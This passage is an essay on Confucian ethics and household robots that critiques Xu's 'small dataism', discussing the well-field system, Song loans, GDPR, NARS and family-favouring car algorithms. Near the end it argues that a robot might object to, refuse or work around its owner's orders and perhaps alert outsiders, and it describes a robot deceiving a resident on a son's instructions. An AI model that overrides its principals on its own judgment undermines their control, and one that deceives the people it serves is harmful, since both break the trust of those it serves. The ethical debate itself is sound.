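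Liu could reply that catching the child is obviously the most appropriate decision, so the righteousness rule requires it. But a robot can't follow "do what is most appropriate" unless it already knows what is appropriate. Xu's objection to written rules therefore applies to Confucian rules too, because specific rules miss cases and general ones presuppose the judgement they are supposed to provide. Liu's rules also need ranking when they conflict. Liu's follow-up, *Survey for Confucian Robotic Ethics project*, asks people which virtue should take priority when, for example, obedience conflicts with righteousness.

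Xu thinks Confucians went wrong when they turned custom into explicit rules. Confucius taught the "rectification of names", which holds that a father should live up to the word "father" and a ruler to the word "ruler". In an article on the politics of the Han dynasty, Xu interprets this as a mental shortcut. People who agree on what each title implies can judge a situation quickly, which helps a small community hold together. But the Han ruled a vast empire, where relationships were too complicated for such shortcuts. Xu says Greek and Roman societies developed institutions for slower thinking, while Han scholars spelled out unspoken customs as explicit norms and made everyone act alike. Those who controlled the resources could use the new titles for private gain.

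The same could happen to a corpus of exemplars. Somebody has to choose whose stories go into it, and a family may choose different people than a ministry or a robot manufacturer would.

### "Not a vessel"

Some Confucians would reject the idea of a virtuous machine altogether and consider "Confucian AI" a contradiction in terms. In the *Analects*, Confucius says that the *junzi*, the morally noble person, is not a *qi*, a word that means a vessel but can also mean a tool. Seok (2024) explains in *Digital Confucius and Virtuous AI* that a machine programmed with virtue only delivers the appearance of virtue, as a jug delivers water, whereas a noble person cultivates virtue by living as somebody's child, friend or colleague.

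Seok replies that the objection applies to machines that run on programmed moral rules, but that developers could instead give a system a particular role, such as companion or adviser, and let it learn what each of its relationships requires. He complains that present chatbots treat their users anonymously. He admits that perfect virtue in a machine would be very hard to achieve, and leaves open whether a machine could have the feelings and inner commitment of the Confucian "heart-mind". Di Toro (2026), in *The Morally Noble Person is not a Tool*, concludes from the saying that AI needs some form of moral instruction if it is to live up to the ideal of the noble person.

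The objection is a problem for both Liu and Xu. A vessel has one function, and Liu deliberately confines each robot to one role because she fears what an all-purpose robot might do. Xu wants a robot with general intelligence, which avoids that part of the objection. But a vessel also serves other people's purposes. Liu notes that Confucius expected ministers to counsel their ruler, not obey him blindly. If Xu's robot only carries out its master's wishes, it is still a tool, however versatile. To meet the objection, it would have to be able to tell the head of the family that he was wrong.

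### Nine plots and no records

Xu also uses Confucian thought to judge governments. Confucians looked back to the Zhou dynasty, when local lords under a king largely governed their own territories. Xu contrasts this Zhou-style governance with Qin-style governance, named after the Qin dynasty, which united China in 221 BC and fell in 207 BC. The Qin standardised language, measurements and even the width of chariot axles, and left people little they could hide from the government. Xu describes the dispute between the two styles as one about data.

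His model of government with little data is the "well-field" system. Zhou lords had too few officials to register every taxpayer or measure every field, so they divided land into nine equal squares, like the Chinese character for "well", 井. Eight families each farmed an outer square and together worked the middle one, whose harvest went to the lord. In return, the lord provided security and other services.

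Suppose each plot yields 100 sacks of grain. The lord collects 100 sacks out of 900, a tax of one ninth, and never needs to know what the families harvested. If drought halves every harvest, he gets 50 sacks out of 450, still one ninth. A fixed demand for 100 sacks would have taken 22 per cent of the crop that year. The tax adjusts automatically as long as the middle plot yields about as much as the others.

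| What happens | Middle plot | Eight outer plots together | Lord's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year | 100 sacks | 800 sacks | 11% |
| Drought everywhere | 50 | 400 | 11% |
| Flood on the middle plot only | 20 | 800 | 2% |
| Blight on four outer plots | 100 | 480 | 17% |
| Families neglect the middle plot | 60 | 820 | 7% |

Xu recognises that the system depends on an ecological assumption, that neighbouring plots succeed or fail together, and an ethical one, that the families work honestly on the lord's land. The flood and the blight break the ecological assumption. In the blight year, four families are left with 20 sacks each, but the lord still takes his full 100. He has no record from which he could work out who needs help.

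In the last row, the ethical assumption fails. An extra day's work on a family's own plot feeds that family, while an extra day on the middle plot feeds the lord. Xu thinks kinship and mutual benefit would keep people honest. If they don't, the lord sees only a poor harvest of 60 sacks. To find out whether the weather or the families were to blame, he has to check the other eight plots, which the system was supposed to make unnecessary. A village lord can do this himself, but a distant government would have to send inspectors.

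Historians disagree about whether the system existed in this form. The classic description comes from Mencius, who was advising a ruler in the fourth century BC, long after the period he described. Around 1920 the scholar Hu Shih argued that Mencius had made the system up. Many later historians accept that peasants worked their lords' fields, which an ancient poem in the *Book of Odes* also mentions, but doubt that anyone laid out the countryside in blocks of nine. Xu dates the system's start to the ninth century BC and does not discuss these doubts. An engineer can borrow the idea even if Mencius invented it, but the system is weak historical evidence that government with little data works.

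Xu's case against the Qin style is also mixed. He cites the Han scholar Jia Yi, who thought the dynasty's rapid collapse showed that its methods were fundamentally flawed. Xu also blames centralisation for the stagnation of Chinese science. He argues that the imperial examinations made ambitious men all over China spend their time on the same few classics, while Japan had no such system, so the mathematician Takebe Katahiro was free to develop his own version of calculus. But Xu says the examinations became firmly established under the Song dynasty (960–1279), which produced movable type and early descriptions of the magnetic compass. Standardisation can also protect ordinary people. For example, if a peasant pays his rent by the sack, a standard sack size stops his landlord from taking more by using bigger sacks.

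### The Green Sprouts loans

Xu's most detailed case is the Song dynasty. Its emperors honoured Confucian scholars, but he regards it as a golden age of Qin-style governance presented as Confucian. The state kept an army of 1.2 million out of a population of 90 million and was heading for bankruptcy. It tried to shrink the army but failed because officers and officials resisted forced retirement. The chancellor Wang Anshi then looked for new income.

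Under Wang's Green Sprouts law of 1069, the government lent to farmers while their crops were still growing and collected the debt after the harvest with interest, usually 20 per cent of the loan. Wang presented the loans as help for poor people who could not borrow cheaply elsewhere. Xu says that in practice they were semi-compulsory for nearly all taxpayers and were meant to make money for the state.

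The leading Confucian scholars Sima Guang, Ouyang Xiu and Su Shi opposed the law because they thought it would corrupt officials, who were supposed to teach the people, not lend them money. Xu restates this as an objection to gathering data. He says a good official resists the urge to collect information about people's finances even when it could benefit them, so finding out who urgently needed a loan was itself a moral failing.

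This restatement changes the argument. The critics, as Xu reports them, objected to officials lending for profit, which would have been just as corrupting without records. A loan that nearly everyone must take also requires less knowledge of people's needs than a loan for those short of food. If officials pushed loans on farmers who didn't need them, better information might have prevented some of the debt, so the case is stronger evidence against compulsion than against data.

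Xu also blames the law too much for the dynasty's defeat. He says the loans drove many peasants into debt and led to famine and unrest, and that opponents stopped them too late to save the Northern Song, which fell to Jurchen invaders in 1127. But the dynasty fell 58 years after the law began, and many other things went wrong in between, including a disastrous alliance with the Jurchen.

Xu compares Confucian opposition to the loans with Republican criticism of the Affordable Care Act, the American health-care law that required people to buy insurance. He thinks Confucians wanted strong social authority, exercised through ritual by families, clans and local communities, so he doesn't consider them libertarians. A clan might need to know what its members could afford to contribute to a ceremony, but it would not pass that information to the capital. Xu believes that family and local ties leave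 local leaders less room to exploit what they know.

Those ties do not protect everyone. A widow with no relatives nearby has no clan to turn to, and a poor farmer may find that the head of his clan is also the local moneylender. Such people might have good reason to want a distant official to know about their debts.

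## Small data and the loyal household robot

Xu thinks the Qin style of government has returned, with technology companies in the place of emperors. He calls their approach "big dataism", which means building AI and governing people by collecting data centrally and on a large scale. He describes himself as the philosophical representative of a Mandarin-speaking campaign for the opposite, "small dataism". In his prize essay, he proposes putting it into practice with a household robot that keeps a family's data at home and puts the family first.

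### Three charges against big data

Xu's first criticism is that companies can hide their values in the training of a system. Xu notes that anyone can check whether a program has correctly recognised Brad Pitt in a film still, but a program that learns to judge whether a man is handsome, or whether a remark is provocative, has learned somebody's taste. Developers need not tell the public how they chose the training examples, and Xu thinks most legislators understand too little of the technology to find out. Xu (2023) had made a related complaint in *ChatGPT 时代我们的“脸面”何在* ("Where Is Our 'Face' in the Age of ChatGPT?"), objecting that ChatGPT's training strips out the "faces" of the people who supplied its knowledge. He feared this would harm scientific research, which relies on scientists caring about their reputations.

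The values are not completely hidden, though. Xu cites a study by Shibani Santurkar and colleagues, academics from outside the company, as evidence of political bias in ChatGPT. Ordinary users can read about that study even though they couldn't have run it themselves.

He also argues that big dataism standardises behaviour. The Qin punished people who used the wrong measures, whereas short-video platforms reward people for staying with the chance that the next clip will be funny. Xu says the algorithms have made twenty to thirty seconds the standard length, which is too short for any complicated argument. Han Feizi, a philosopher who helped shape Qin-style government, wanted forced labour to keep people too busy to resist, and Xu thinks endless video has the same effect without force. This is a reasonable complaint about the format, although two people on the same platform may see entirely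 different videos. It is also hard to see how his remedy would help, since a robot that cooks dinner doesn't stop its owner from watching videos on a phone.

Xu's last charge is that big dataism weakens communities. He cites the television drama *The Chair*, in which students film a professor mockingly imitating Hitler, edit the clip and put it online, where people take him for a Nazi. Confucian students could have criticised him in private, Xu says, but respect would have stopped them from publishing the video. Xu adds that creators who depend on clicks must please strangers, so they drop whatever is too local.

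An example about an invented professor can't show how often this happens. Xu gives better evidence in his 2025 article on DeepSeek, which cites research by Hunt Allcott's team. The team paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections and found that they became less polarised. This links Facebook to political division, but it doesn't show that teachers or village elders lost any authority.

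### Why he expects little from regulation

The obvious remedy is law, and Xu takes the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as his example. He calls it Kantian partly because it protects people's data even when they are offline, just as Kant held that people can own things they are nowhere near. His other reason is that it respects the sovereignty of member states, since a company active in several of them deals mainly with the regulator in the country of its main establishment.

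Xu finds regulation through the GDPR slow and expensive. In 2021 Luxembourg's regulator fined Amazon $886.6 million, Amazon disputed the decision, and Xu expected years of appeals. His more basic objection is that developers can learn from the GDPR what to avoid but not what to build. He thinks it can delay the harm, but preventing it requires a competing technology. He expects such regulation to become obsolete once small-data machines exist.

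One disputed fine is weak evidence, since a company may change its conduct while it appeals. A bigger problem with the prediction about obsolescence is that keeping data in the house, while it protects the family from companies, doesn't protect family members from one another. Mrs Lin's son could read the robot's record of what she told her doctor without any data leaving the flat. The GDPR might not help her either, because it exempts purely household activities, so homes with such robots could need new laws.

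### A robot for the family

Xu wants a robot that has a body and can cook and care for the sick. He writes that it should be "more like a family member" and loyal enough to put its master's guidance and interests first. It would extend what the head of a family can do, which matters in ageing societies with few children. That would help families hold their own against large organisations.

He illustrates this with *Star Wars*, where Han Solo and the rebels could not have resisted the Galactic Empire without R2-D2, which repairs machines, and C-3PO, which knows more than six million forms of communication. Xu also imagines Confucius with droids among his disciples, strong enough to prevent Qin-style government from emerging. He isn't worried that the robots would create a new central power, because there are many families and each robot would serve its own.

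That balance depends on who owns the robots and who makes them. A rich clan could buy fifty robots. If one manufacturer supplied robots to a million homes and could change all their software overnight, it would have great power over those families even without seeing any of their data.

Xu gives several reasons why a large language model could not run such a robot. A spaceship would have too little data about unexplored planets, too little electricity and no network. On Earth, companies design for "normal users", but a household may speak a rare dialect, own odd furniture or include someone with a complicated illness. A robot connected to a company could also expose the household's private life. Yang Qingfeng, Xu's colleague at Fudan, shares this worry about privacy. He told 新民周刊 (2025), a Shanghai news magazine, that humanoid robots can recognise family members' faces and learn their habits,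 and the magazine warned that such a robot could become a mobile bugging device.

### Three technical candidates

Xu first points to expert systems to show that AI can do without big data. These older programs store specialists' knowledge and apply it to particular cases. A doctor's rules for diagnosing anaemia, for example, would fit on a small computer in the home. Xu thinks the reliance on experts suits Confucian respect for authority. He admits that these systems are notoriously bad at learning and at handling ambiguous situations. They also use the rule-list approach, so his own objections to written rules apply to them.

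His next candidate is I-JEPA, which comes from Yann LeCun's research at Meta. The system takes part of an image and predicts an abstract description of the hidden part instead of every pixel, which saves computation. If a robot sees a table leg sticking out from behind a sofa, for example, it can infer a table without working out the grain of the wood.

In 2024 Xu said LeCun's architecture did not need extensive training data. A year later he described it as learning from large numbers of examples, in a process similar to a language model's pre-training. By that description, it is an alternative to language models but hardly a small-data approach. He also decided that it works at too low a level, because it handles images, whereas social prejudices involve abstract ideas. He now wants to supplement it with NARS, Pei Wang's reasoning system.

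NARS does learn from very little. It attaches two numbers to each belief:

- frequency = positive evidence ÷ total evidence
- confidence = total evidence ÷ (total evidence + *k*)

The constant *k* sets how quickly confidence grows, and is 1 in the example below. Suppose Mrs Lin sometimes dozes off before supper, and her robot is learning whether to wake her. It counts an evening as positive if she is glad it woke her.

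| What has happened so far | Positive / total | Frequency | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One evening, and she was glad | 1 / 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Four evenings, glad on three | 3 / 4 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Eight evenings, cross on the last four | 3 / 8 | 0.38 | 0.89 |

After one evening, the robot has a perfect record but little confidence in it. After eight evenings, it has good reason to let her sleep. Frequency has fallen, but confidence has risen because it measures the amount of evidence, not whether that evidence supports or contradicts a belief.

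A long habit is harder to change. If Mrs Lin has been glad on a hundred evenings, one bad evening lowers the frequency only to 0.99. Yet people sometimes change their minds after a single event. In Xu's example, from the novel *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*, the general Zhang Fei thinks the strategist Kongming is a rustic until he sees him win one battle. Xu explains such changes by the weight people give to a source they trust. A designer could let a doctor's advice to leave Mrs Lin asleep count as a hundred bad evenings, which would lower the frequency to 0.50 at once.

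Somebody must then set the weights. Xu observes that one community trusts a father most and another trusts a teacher most, and he welcomes this as cultural diversity. But a robot that gives a father's word the weight of a hundred cases will learn his mistakes as quickly as his good judgments. Somebody must also decide what counts as positive evidence. The table records whether waking Mrs Lin pleases her. If the designers had asked whether it pleased her son, the same formulas would have produced a different norm.

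### Running locally and learning from little

By 2025 Xu had a real example of local AI in DeepSeek, whose model people can download, run on their own machines and train further. Xu calls this the Zhou-style route, as opposed to the Qin-style route of ChatGPT, which OpenAI controls centrally.

Some of the objections in his essay don't apply to a downloaded model. It needs no network, and what the family says to it can stay in the flat. Downloadable models can also now compete with all but the newest closed ones, so a household that chooses privacy gives up much less capability than it would have in 2024. Power is still a constraint on a spaceship, but much less of one in a flat with mains electricity.

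Running a model locally does not change how it was trained, so a local model is not necessarily a small-data one. Xu accepts that the liberal slant he found in DeepSeek's advice on marriage would remain wherever the model ran.

He also sees a danger in local control, because anyone who can retrain a model can remove its safeguards. He now wants a system that protects cultural differences, as the Zhou style requires, and excludes extreme ideas, as the Qin style requires. His list of extreme ideas includes terrorism and xenophobia, but also separatism and subversion. Governments usually decide what counts as subversion, so this gives the state some control over which ideas a household's machine must exclude, which is hard to reconcile with the essay.

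One of Xu's tests raises a further doubt about small data, because the model with more of the right data understood the local culture better. The novelist Liu Qing described a group of village girls with *cu*, a word for a cluster, as of plants. Xu told ChatGPT that the word conveyed how close the girls were, and it replied with generalities about personal space in different cultures. DeepSeek explained the plant image and compared it to a line in the *Book of Odes*. The answers may be about two years apart, since Xu reported on ChatGPT's handling of such phrases in a 2023 book, but he attributes DeepSeek's success mainly to its having more Chinese text.

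Xu's best argument that a little data can be enough comes from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer. German students ranked American cities by population more accurately than American students did, because they knew so little that they judged the more famous city to be larger. But fame was useful only because journalists, filmmakers and travellers had been talking about the bigger cities for decades. The students needed little data of their own because other people had already processed a great deal.

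A household robot might work the same way, using a model that is trained on masses of text and video and then learns one family's habits from a few examples. Leading models can already work out the rules of unfamiliar games, and one can learn from a page of notes that Mrs Lin calls the kettle by a dialect name. This would address Xu's worry about unusual homes, though not his demand for small data. Physical skills are harder to learn from notes. When 1X opened orders for its home robot NEO in October 2025, it planned to have remote staff guide the robot through chores it had not learned, so strangers would see into the home through the robot's cameras.

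Xu also thinks it unwise for China to compete on quantity of data while Western countries restrict its access to advanced chips. That is a sensible reason to fund research on NARS, whether or not large models can run a good household robot.

### When the master is wrong

Even if the technology works and the robot is loyal, its priorities can conflict. Xu asks it to put its master's guidance and interests first. If Mrs Lin is the master and tells the robot to throw her tablets away, it can either follow her guidance or protect her interests. The essay doesn't say which comes first.

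The problem is worse if the master is her son, who manages her money and has been spending it. If he tells the robot to say that the telephone is broken whenever she wants to ring the bank, a robot that only obeys will help him steal from her.

Confucian tradition does not ask for that kind of obedience. The *Analects* tells children to object gently when their parents are wrong, and to remain respectful if the parents won't listen. In the firmer *Classic of Filial Piety*, Confucius says that a son must speak up when his father is about to do wrong, and that merely following orders does not make him a good son. Xunzi, a Confucian of the third century BC, said that one should follow what is right rather than one's father. Xu admires the Song officials who opposed their chancellor's loans even though the emperor backed the loans.

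So a Confucian robot should at least tell the son that he is wrong. The texts differ on what it should do if he repeats the order. On the gentler view, it keeps objecting politely, and Mrs Lin still can't ring the bank. On Xunzi's view, it refuses, and perhaps dials the number for her. Objecting is also a weaker check from a machine. A ruler lost an able official and some of his reputation when a minister resigned in protest, but the son can change the settings of a robot that objects.

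The robot might also need to tell someone outside the family, and the Confucian tradition is less help with this. In the *Analects*, a governor praises a man who testified against his own father for stealing a sheep. Confucius replies that where he comes from, fathers and sons cover for each other. Xu similarly says that a son with any respect for his father would not upload a video of him behaving badly. That is good advice if the behaviour is only embarrassing, but if the father is beating his wife, the recording may be her best evidence, and a robot that keeps everything at home protects him.

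Even *Star Wars* is an awkward model of loyalty. Luke Skywalker's uncle, the head of the household, buys R2-D2 to work on the family farm. The droid disobeys him and runs away at the first opportunity to complete a mission for Princess Leia, which helps to save the galaxy.

Yang suggests a different starting point in 新民周刊. He would treat humanoid robots as "potential others", not purely as tools, with some firm basic values built in and room to learn beyond them. One of those values could be a rule that the robot must never help anyone cut a resident off from outside help. The son could not then change the rule, but somebody outside the family would have to write it.

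### Other people's families

A robot that is loyal to one family may also harm people who don't belong to it. Sui and Sunday Grève (2024), in *A Confucian Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, studied how far people want a machine to favour their relatives. They surveyed two groups of 200 people in China. One group imagined being at the switch in the trolley problem. The other said whether they would buy a driverless car that, if its brakes failed, would sacrifice one person to save five pedestrians. In both scenarios, the person who would die was first a stranger, then the respondent, then a member of the respondent's family.

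| Who dies so that five live | Would divert the tram | Would buy the car |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger | 66.5% | 58% |
| The respondent | 54% | 42% |
| A family member | 33.5% | 37% |

Most people would not sacrifice a relative, and in the tram group they were much more willing to sacrifice themselves. In the car group, the difference was only ten people. Everybody answered the questions in the same order, so earlier answers may have influenced later ones. An earlier American study also found that people were concerned for their families in such cases, so the result is not unique to China.

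Sui and Sunday Grève propose a car that gives each person a weight between 0 and 1. In their example, a family member has a weight of 0.9 and a stranger 0.1. If driving on would kill five strangers and swerving would kill the relative, the car drives on, because the strangers' weights total only 0.5. It would choose at random between the relative and nine strangers, and would sacrifice the relative only to save ten or more. Owners could choose their own weights. To prevent abuse, Sui and Sunday Grève suggest limiting special protection to people who agree to give it to each other.

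The survey supports Xu's belief that many people want machines that favour their families. But respondents answered only as the person at the switch or the buyer of the car, never as a pedestrian. A family might own one car that favours them, but whenever they cross a road they depend on other people's cars, where they count as strangers worth 0.1 each. In reply to a similar objection, Sui and Sunday Grève say that nobody will buy a car unless its algorithm is acceptable to car owners. That explains how to sell the car, but pedestrians have not agreed to the algorithm.

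Favouring a family is also different from obeying its head. A respondent who refuses to sacrifice her mother may be just as unwilling to let her brother command her mother's robot, but the survey did not cover that.

Confucians hold that concern should begin with family and extend outwards, as Mencius taught. The sociologist Fei Xiaotong compared Chinese social ties to the rings that spread when a stone falls into a lake, with close kin at the centre and neighbours further out. A robot designed on this model would give the most care to its own household and somewhat less to neighbours, but it would still give strangers enough care to put down Mrs Lin's supper and catch the toddler on the stairs.
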